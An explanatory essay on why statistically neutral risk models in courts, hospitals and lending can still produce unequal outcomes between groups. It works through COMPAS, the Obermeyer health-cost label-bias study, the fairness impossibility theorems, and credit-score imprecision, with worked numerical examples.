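# How Neutral AI Models Produce Unequal Outcomes in Unequal Settings

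## What counts as a neutral model and as an unequal outcome

Courts, hospitals, banks and welfare agencies use predictive models to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, fall ill, default on a loan or neglect a child. An official then uses the estimate to make a decision, or sometimes a fixed rule determines it. Researchers commonly check such models for bias by comparing their outputs across groups, such as men and women or Black and white patients. A model can pass this check and still leave one group worse off once people use it, because the check doesn't cover what happens after the model produces its output.

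In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant. The case description presented the defendant as either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and it either included or left out an assessment of the risk of reoffending. The same risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one.

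The judges in this experiment sentenced hypothetical defendants, and they may take more care with a real one in the room. But the experiment had a comparison group of judges who saw no assessment. Without it, a researcher who found that poor defendants received longer sentences than affluent ones with the same score could not tell whether the score had contributed or whether judges would have sentenced them that way anyway. People use "unequal outcome" loosely, both for a gap that exists after a model arrives and for a gap that the model's use caused. Showing that the model's use caused the gap takes a comparison like this one, which field studies often have to improvise.

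A *disparity* is any difference between groups in decisions, errors or later outcomes, whether or not it is unfair. The legal term *disparate impact*, which refers to the unequal effect of a rule that is neutral on its face, is sometimes used to imply unfairness.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A *risk score* is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend, default, fall ill and so on. A *group* can be any set of people someone has reason to compare, though most studies compare people by race, sex or income. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members for whom the predicted event occurs. The *threshold* is the score at which the decision changes, for example from release to detention.

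*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the risk threshold for detention from costs and benefits. Let c be the cost of detaining one person and b the benefit of preventing one crime. Detaining someone who would offend with probability r yields an average net benefit of r × b − c, so the expected benefit covers the cost once r reaches c/b. If b is twice c, a court should detain people whose risk is 50% or higher. The derivation assumes that b and c are the same for everyone, which is often doubtful.

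A hypothetical example introduces the remaining terms. A court's model gives every defendant a score of either 20% or 60%, and the court detains everyone who scores 60%. Suppose we also know what each detained person would have done if released, which no real court can know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 20%, released | 50 people, 10 reoffend | 75 people, 15 reoffend |
| Score 60%, detained | 50 people, 30 would reoffend | 25 people, 15 would reoffend |
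| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who do not reoffend. In group A, the false positive rate is 33%, but 40% of flagged people do not reoffend. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* words its definition of the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who do not reoffend.

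*Calibration within groups* holds when people with the same score experience the event equally often, whichever group they belong to. The invented model has this property because, in both groups, one in five people with the low score and three in five with the high score reoffend.

### Four senses of "neutral"

A vendor who calls a risk model neutral may mean any of four things. The simplest is that group membership is not among the model's inputs, so two people who differ only in race or sex get the same score. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who call this anti-classification, point out that American officials used literacy tests that did not mention race to keep African Americans from voting until the 1960s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object more radically. They argue that a hiring model that has learned to favour mathematics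 graduates still takes sex into account if being steered towards mathematics is part of what being male means in that society.

Someone who rejects that view of what sex is can still find that ignoring sex causes errors. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates reoffending risk for American courts, did not take sex into account in its scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that in data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five. The scores were therefore not calibrated by sex, and a judge who applied one threshold to everybody would have detained some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

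Developers of risk tools typically test for calibration within groups. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends it as the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. He argues that if a score has different evidential weight for different groups, it treats people differently because of their group. His version is stricter than the definition above because it also requires that, among people who score 60% in each group, 60% have the predicted outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that under the looser definition, a model would count as calibrated even if it assigned each person one minus their true risk and so ranked everyone backwards.

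A model can be calibrated in the strict sense and still cause harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by postal district. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose careful borrowers default 4% of the time and risky ones 36%, regardless of district or race. In the north district seven in eight applicants are careful, so the default rate is 8%. In the south district half are careful, so the rate is 20%. Within each district the mix is the same for Black and white applicants. Black and white applicants with the same score therefore default equally often, which means the scores are calibrated by race. The bank lends to anyone who scores below 10%. If most Black applicants live in the south, the bank rejects most of them, including careful ones with a true risk of 4%, while it lends to risky borrowers in the north with a true risk of 36%. This closely resembles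 redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to minority neighbourhoods, and a designer could cause it unintentionally by forgetting to collect incomes and credit histories.

Equality of error rates requires matching false positive rates, false negative rates or both. The model in the table matches neither. Among people who would have stayed out of trouble, the court detains members of group A more than twice as often as members of group B. A model can also have equal error rates and fail other tests. Suppose a model flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not, in each of two groups of 100. If 50 people reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second, a flag is correct 80% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have both calibrated scores and equal error rates. Alexandra Chouldechova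 observed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that calibrated scores also do not guarantee equal positive predictive values once a threshold divides them into two categories. Above the threshold, one group may consist mostly of people with a risk of 90% and the other mostly of people with a risk of 60%.

Neutrality can also be defined for individuals, as giving the same score to any two people who are alike in all relevant respects. Almost everyone accepts this principle, but it settles very little because people can disagree about what is relevant. If the bank gives different scores to two careful borrowers in different districts, it seems to violate the principle, but it can reply that district is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that both sides in the public dispute over whether COMPAS was fair to Black defendants could appeal to this principle.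 One side could ask that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend, and the other that people equally likely to reoffend get the same score.

Corbett-Davies and Goel interpret the maxim as requiring that people who pose similar risks be treated alike. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as the data allow, using sex or race where these improve the estimate, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. This rule is not blind to sex or race, and it will usually produce different error rates across groups. It is a reasonable default for bail or credit, but risk is not always the right basis for treating people differently. Airports scan every traveller's bag even though travellers differ in the danger they pose, and many people would find selective searches less fair.

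A claim that a model is neutral therefore needs to specify the test used, the groups compared, and the quantity predicted. Hu argues that a model that is not perfectly accurate cannot be calibrated for every group to which people belong, so one that is calibrated for Black and white defendants may not be calibrated for young Black women. The predicted quantity matters because a model can be calibrated for arrests but not for crimes.

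### From data to outcome

All these tests apply to scores, or to the decisions that a mechanical threshold would produce from them, which are only part of a longer process. Someone collects records, and a model turns them into a score. An official or a rule turns the score into a decision. The person then receives a resource, such as a loan or a nurse's time, or a penalty, such as detention. Months or years later, the person does or does not have a job, a home, good health or a new arrest.

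Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, emphasize the distinction between predicting and deciding. Different people, departments or even companies often do the two jobs, and a prediction helps or harms people only when someone acts on it. A bank deciding on a loan considers the interest rate and its business strategy as well as the probability of repayment, so identical predictions can lead to different decisions.

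Two defendants with identical scores can still face different outcomes. The judge may interpret the same score differently for each, as happened in the sentencing experiment. Megan Stevenson, a researcher quoted in The Intercept (2020), said that judges in Kentucky's bail courts similarly took a "moderate risk" label as a sign of low risk in white defendants and of higher risk in Black defendants. Even if the judge sets the same bail for both, one may be able to pay it and the other may not. The effect of a false alarm also depends on what it triggers, since a person whom the model wrongly classes as high-risk is harmed if the result is jail but may benefit if it is a place in a support programme.

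Suppose next that both people, who have the same score, spend the same ten days in detention. One person's employer may keep the job open while the other's does not. The consequences end up in police, court or credit records, which developers use to build the next model.

When we compare groups rather than matched pairs, the threshold is another source of unequal outcomes. In the table, the court applies a single rule to calibrated scores and detains 50 people from group A and 25 from group B.

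People can also narrow a gap when they act on a model's output. The pooled cohort equations, a widely used formula for estimating a patient's ten-year risk of an adverse cardiovascular event, overestimate that risk for East Asians. According to Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), clinicians often prescribe statins to East Asian patients at a different cut-off from the usual 7.5%. The formula is poorly calibrated for these patients, and doctors compensate by applying it unevenly. An audit of the formula alone would miss this correction, just as an audit of the risk assessment alone would have missed what the judges did. Green (2021) argues more generally, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, that analyzing a single decision procedure in isolation can lead people to judge a model fair while inequality grows.

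Scantamburlo and colleagues hold that a prediction model cannot in itself be the reason for unfairness, though they do give modelers duties, such as supplying any information the decision-maker needs to look after fairness. Their claim still understates modelers' responsibility, because someone has to choose which recorded quantity the model will predict before any decision-maker uses a score.

### Predicting cost to find need

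American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital. They had access to its inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later records, which outside researchers seldom get. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

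The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The model was roughly calibrated within groups for cost, since Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Average scores were also close, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients, so comparing them would not have suggested a problem.

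The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

A gap in medical spending explains both findings. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending a year than white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover was not the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, to distrust of the health system, and to the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. People who receive less care have lower medical bills, so a model that predicts bills accurately will tend to rank a Black patient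 below an equally sick white one. This is *label bias*, the error that arises when the gap between the recorded quantity a model predicts (its label) and the quantity that matters differs across groups.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th-percentile cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That often-quoted figure relies on patients' recorded illness, which a working model would have to predict. For a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, without race, each on a different label. The table shows what the patients in each model's top 3% accounted for.

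| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three perform similarly by ordinary measures, and a developer could have defended choosing any of them. But choosing one over another can nearly double the Black share of the group given priority for help.

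Doctors could have corrected the ranking but hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the P value they report for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is 0.83, so even that small correction is doubtful.

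The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

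According to Stanford HAI's account of Shah's view, the algorithm predicted costs in an unbiased way, and the unfairness came from treating cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues blame the choice of label and note that the software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Both descriptions fit the facts, but where the remedy lay matters more than what the model is called. Most of the gap closed when the developers changed what the model predicted, with no change to the doctors or the threshold. If a better label would remove a disparity, the model is biased about the thing that matters, even if it predicts its current label neutrally. The phrase "unequal outcomes from a neutral model" should describe cases where the label is sound and a gap still appears through the threshold, the official, the stakes or the feedback into later data. Everyday usage does not separate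 these two kinds of case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records that "algorithmic bias" serves as shorthand for problems at every stage from framing the question to deployment.

Later work has made label bias easier to detect when someone has measured the quantity that matters. In 2025 *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method called AEquity on the same problem. The method identified the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept cost as the label and varied the inputs, using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model used 128 predictors, all about current health. Another used 150, including past spending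 and demographics, but the additional predictors mainly helped it forecast cost. The smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and it also enrolled more Black patients at every programme size they tried.

Criminal justice offers no such check, because nobody has a record of who commits crimes, only of whom the police arrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences and is less likely to offend again, but more likely to be rearrested. A model that uses neighbourhood can then predict rearrest correctly but misjudge which of the two is more likely to commit another crime. When the researchers tested this on 25,918 felony cases, they had to simulate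 the offending, and whether knowing the neighbourhood improved the predictions depended on how they assumed it was related to offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent offences, where researchers believe the distortion is smaller. That reduces the doubt, but courts can still test a risk score's calibration only for rearrest and have to assume that it is calibrated for crime.

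## Why different base rates give unequal errors and decisions

Even when a model is trained to predict exactly the event that matters and its scores are calibrated within groups, its errors can fall more heavily on one group. If the event is more common in one group, that group will usually have more false alarms and the other more missed cases.

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each. A model rates each person either "high", meaning a 70% chance of the event, or "low", meaning a 20% chance, and these chances are correct in both groups. The base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. If h is the share of a group rated high, the group's base rate equals 0.7h + 0.2(1 − h), so the model rates 60% of group A and 20% of group B high.

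| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 600 people, 420 with the event | 200 people, 140 with the event |
| Rated low | 400 people, 80 with the event | 800 people, 160 with the event |
| Positive predictive value | 420 of 600 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 500 (16%) | 160 of 300 (53%) |

Each rating, high or low, means the same thing in both groups. Yet among people for whom the event does not occur, the model flags members of A four times as often as members of B. Among people for whom it does occur, the model misses members of B more than three times as often as members of A. The total number of errors is similar, with 260 in A and 220 in B. But A has three times as many flagged people, and therefore three times as many false alarms. It also has fewer people without the event, which raises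 its false alarm rate further.

### Chouldechova's identity

The same bookkeeping works for any group and any yes-or-no flag. Let p be the base rate in a group of N people, and write PPV, FPR and FNR for the positive predictive value and the two error rates. The event occurs for pN people, and the model flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the event gives the false positive rate:

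FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is 1 × 0.429 × 0.84 = 0.36 for group A and 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.467 = 0.086 for group B, which matches the table.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact*, where Chouldechova published the identity, uses it to show that if two groups have different base rates and the same positive predictive value, below 100%, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. If the false negative rates are equal, the false positive rates must differ in proportion to p/(1 − p), the odds of the event, which are 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B. Even if the model missed only 16% of cases in B, as it does in A, its false positive rate would be 15% in B and 36% in A. If a designer instead required A's error rates in both groups, only half of the flagged people in B would have the event, compared with 70% in A.

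### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

One might hope that the conflict comes from cutting scores into two categories, and that a finer score would avoid it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it would not. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the strict sense that a score of 60% means a 60% chance of the event.
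- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the event occurs have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the event does not occur have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

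The proof starts from the fact that calibrated scores add up to the number of events. If 100 people score 60%, their scores sum to 60, and 60 of them have the event. Summing over every score in a group of N people gives a total of pN. Now let x be the average score of people without the event and y the average score of people with it. The same total is (1 − p)N × x + pN × y. Setting the two equal and dividing by N gives

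(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

For each base rate this is a straight line, and the group's pair of averages must lie on it. Balance requires both groups to have the same x and the same y, so their shared pair must lie on both lines. Lines for different base rates have different slopes and cross only at the point x = 0, y = 1. At that point everyone without the event scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the groups can share any point on them.

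In the example, the average prediction for people without the event is 0.38 in group A and 0.24 in group B. For people with the event, it is 0.62 in group A and 0.43 in group B. Each group's two averages lie on that group's own line, so no redesign of the model could make both averages the same in the two groups without breaking calibration or making the predictions perfect.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict reoffending or default perfectly. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. The score that Kleinberg and colleagues use to show this possibility gives everyone the same number, the base rate, so a decision-maker can't use it to distinguish between individuals. They also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Small differences in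 base rates may therefore lead to only small violations of the conditions.

Letting the model use group membership does not help, because the theorem covers models that do. Replacing the model with a person does not help either, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the result holds for any way of assigning risk, including human judgement. Even a judge who estimated every defendant's risk without bias would make unequal errors. The theorem does not depend on why the base rates differ or on whether the records behind them are accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

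### The COMPAS dispute

A public dispute about the COMPAS risk tool led Kleinberg and his co-authors to the problem. In May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept only those whom the county had scored before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a flag. The table gives rates calculated from ProPublica's counts.

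| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended despite a low score | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica's main evidence of bias in COMPAS was that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was racially neutral because its predictions were correct about equally often for Black and white defendants, and it accused ProPublica of neglecting base rates.

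ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures could both be right because they divide the same counts differently. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended and compared their COMPAS scores, while Northpointe grouped them by score and compared how often they reoffended. An imperfect tool could not have given equal results on both measures for groups with base rates of 51% and 39%.

The identity also shows why the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, COMPAS flagged 1.38 times as large a share of those who reoffended, and there were 0.85 times as many false alarms per correct flag. Multiplying these three ratios gives 1.91, the ratio of the two false positive rates.

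Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as a flag inflated the errors. When ProPublica counted only high scores, however, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have a high score. That objection fails, but two of ProPublica's other answers do too. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters turned to likelihood ratios, which they described as independent of base rates. A likelihood ratio here is the share of reoffenders flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders flagged. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own counts show the reverse, 59% against 63%. Rearranging the identity shows why the ratios differ:

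(1 − FNR)/FPR = PPV/(1 − PPV) × (1 − p)/p

If two groups have equal positive predictive values but different base rates, their likelihood ratios must differ. In the invented example, the ratios are 2.3 for group A and 5.4 for group B, although the model treats the two groups identically.

ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for criminal history, age, sex and whether the person went on to reoffend, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Adjusting for later reoffending doesn't remove the effect of base rates, because it compares people who had the same outcome, as error rates do. A calibrated score can therefore produce such a gap whenever base rates still differ after the other adjustments, so the regression adds less evidence of bias than ProPublica supposed.

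ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that by the end of 2016 four research groups had independently concluded that no formula could pass both tests. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who favoured equal error rates, told the reporters that without them one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The share of flags that were correct stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so a flagged Black defendant would have been noticeably more likely to reoffend than a flagged white one. Broward County said that it had not changed how it used the scores.

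The exact figures are uncertain. ProPublica estimated that about 4% of its matches between scores and criminal records were wrong, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important data error in the files on reoffending within two years. But the two tests conflict as long as the base rates differ, whatever the exact figures are.

### Did equal scores mean equal risk?

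The defence of COMPAS assumes that people with the same score pose the same risk whatever their race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found this to be roughly true. Among defendants with a score of seven, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. But the last row of the table above suggests a discrepancy among defendants with low scores, of whom 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants reoffended.

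In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) examined when people were rearrested as well as whether they were. They followed 8,690 Broward defendants from release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the data. Among defendants with low scores, police rearrested 23% of those who were Black and 17% of those who were white. The difference became statistically detectable after about nine months. There may have been too few arrests before then to reveal it, so the delay does not show that the two groups started out alike.

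The low category covers scores 1 to 4, so a gap would appear if Black defendants mostly scored 4 and white defendants mostly scored 1. Han and colleagues therefore compared people with identical scores. The gap remained, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.033, against 0.0005 for the whole category). It also remained after adjustment for other recorded characteristics: at any given time, low-scoring Black defendants were rearrested at a 25% higher rate than low-scoring white defendants. Han and colleagues detected no gap among people with medium or high scores, but those groups were smaller, and only 396 white defendants had high scores, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

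Northpointe's claim of neutrality therefore holds only approximately. The flag was about equally reliable for both races, but a low score did not indicate quite the same risk for Black and white defendants, at least over a year or two. A developer who claims calibration should say how long the follow-up lasted, since a six-month check of these data would have found nothing wrong.

This failure is also the opposite of the bias ProPublica alleged. Relative to white defendants, COMPAS understated how often police would rearrest Black defendants with low scores. Raising those scores to restore calibration would flag more Black defendants and so widen the gap in false positive rates. Because arrests are a distorted measure of crime, the rearrest data don't show whether COMPAS also understated Black defendants' risk of committing crimes. Han and colleagues suggest that the difference in rearrests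 may come from unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release, or from police watching some people more closely. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### One threshold and different spreads of risk

Groups with equal base rates can still have different error rates. Suppose a group C has 1,000 people, each with a 30% risk, so that its base rate is 30%, the same as group B's in the example. A court that detains anyone whose risk is above 50% detains 200 people from B and nobody from C. The false positive rate is 8.6% in B and zero in C, because risk is concentrated in some members of B but is the same for everyone in C.

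A court's standard shows in how it treats marginal defendants, those whose risk is right at the threshold. Detention rates and false positive rates are averages over everyone above the threshold, and most of those people may be nowhere near it. Two groups can therefore face the same threshold and have very different averages. Neither a gap in false positive rates nor the absence of one shows whether the court held both groups to the same standard. Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

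Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the effect of a single threshold in Broward County. They built their own model to predict rearrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race, and simulated detaining the riskiest 30% of 3,377 defendants. This rule would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not commit a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. A larger share of Black defendants had high estimated risks, partly because they more often had prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending.

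Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best way for a court to equalize false positive rates is to set a different threshold for each group. In the two-group example, the court could lower group A's rate to 8.6% by releasing about 457 of the 600 people it rates high, but 320 of those released would go on to offend. Or it could raise group B's rate to 36% by detaining 240 people with a 20% risk, 192 of whom would not have offended. Either way, it would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

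The researchers then estimated how much worse outcomes in Broward County would be under several such requirements than under the single threshold, assuming that 30% of defendants are detained in every scenario.

| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
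| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative to the safest possible rule under this model, which no court was following, so they do not show that violent crime would rise above its actual level. The calculation also gives every detention the same weight and ignores long-term effects on the people detained. The numbers would differ in a court with a different detention rate or population. But in other courts too, when risk is distributed differently in two groups, equalizing their false positive rates means detaining some people who pose less risk than others whom the court releases.

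*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people regard such equalizing as fair. In the study, 85 people rated systems that detect cancer in patients of two unnamed races. Participants saw the accuracy of models trained separately on each race, and sometimes how much training data each race had. They then rated three combined systems. One matched the accuracy of the better separate model for both races, one gave both races the average of the two accuracies, and one kept the original difference.

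When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that treated the races equally. When the accuracies differed by ten percentage points, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. That preference depended on the apparent cause of the difference. When the race with better results also had more training data, participants had no clear favourite. When it had less, a lack of data could not explain the other race's worse results, and participants more clearly favoured keeping the difference.

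The sample was small and mostly technical, and the survey dates from the winter of 2023–24. The study also used accuracy as a proxy for base rates, and participants did not judge false alarms or detention. They generally rated the system with higher accuracy for both races below the one that kept the gap, even though the more accurate system left nobody worse off. That result is hard to read as a considered view of fairness. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original accuracies as a reference point. The study gives some reason to think that people care about the cause of a gap, but it provides little evidence on whether they would accept unequal false positive rates in a court.

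### When scores are less precise for one group

The spread of a model's scores depends on how much information it has as well as on the spread of risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a court in which 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. A malicious designer uses prior arrests and other records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores these records for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, but when the court applies a single threshold of 30%, it detains some Black defendants and no white ones.

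Lenders can produce a similar pattern without intending to if they have poorer records on one group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, model how a lender should handle a score that contains random error. The lender's best estimate of an applicant's risk is a weighted average of the applicant's own score and the average for the applicant's group:

estimate = (h × s + k × m)/(h + k)

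Here s is the score and m is the group average. The weight h is the precision of the score, which is high when its random error is small, and k is high when group members differ little from one another. As the score gets less precise, the estimate moves towards the group average.

Suppose two groups both have an average creditworthiness of 600 points, and a bank lends to anyone it estimates at 660 or more. An applicant from each group scores 700. The first has a long credit history, so the bank puts 80% of the weight on the score and the rest on the group average, which gives an estimate of 680. The second has a short history, so the bank puts 50% of the weight on the score and estimates 650. The bank accepts the first and rejects the second, although their scores and group averages are identical. A short history can also help an applicant. If the cut-off were 540, an applicant who scores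 500 would get a loan with the short history (an estimate of 550) but not with the long one (520). Less precise scores therefore lead the bank to reject more good borrowers when the cut-off is above the group average, and to accept more bad ones when it is below.

Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, on American credit reports from 2009 to 2017, drawn from a panel of 50 million people. They measured how well it ranked mortgage applicants who later defaulted as riskier than those who did not. Because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, the researchers defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. On AUC, the standard measure of ranking accuracy, the score did 7% worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for the poorest quarter of applicants than for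 the rest.

Blattner and Nelson found that differences in credit files contributed more to the accuracy gap between groups than a model that fit the majority better. They trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, and neither training a separate model for each group nor reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally changed the gap much. Ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have such thin files, and they also more often had past defaults, which made later ones harder to predict. These differences accounted for about half of the accuracy gap. Much of the rest appeared among people with no previous default. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict, but their evidence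 is only suggestive.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated how this imprecision affects mortgage approvals. They compared marginal borrowers, whom a lender only just accepts, with average borrowers. If the lender's information were worthless, both groups would default equally often, so the difference between their default rates indicates how precise the information is. Banks lend more freely shortly before regulators examine how well they serve their communities, and the extra loans show how risky marginal applicants are. From this and other data, they estimated that the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In their simulation, making the scores equally precise closed about half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had turned away even though lending to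 them made economic sense.

The simulation leaves out changes in interest rates and competition, and the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses. Their estimate of one half is therefore less certain than their finding that the scores rank minority applicants less accurately. Auditors testing a model for neutrality often take poor calibration across groups as a sign of systematic bias. But in Blattner and Nelson's simulations, random error alone reproduces the pattern they saw in credit scores, provided the groups differ in their underlying risk of default.

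More accurate prediction can also widen the gap in loan approvals between groups. Blattner and Nelson cite a warning from Fuster and colleagues (2020) that more flexible methods, such as machine learning, can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups. For example, suppose a crude model assigns a 30% risk of default to everyone in a group of 1,000, and a lender rejects anyone above 50%. A better model assigns a 70% risk to 200 of them and a 20% risk to the other 800. The lender used to accept everyone in the group but now rejects 200 people. If the better model puts few members of another group above 50%, a gap opens even though the predictions for both groups have become more accurate.

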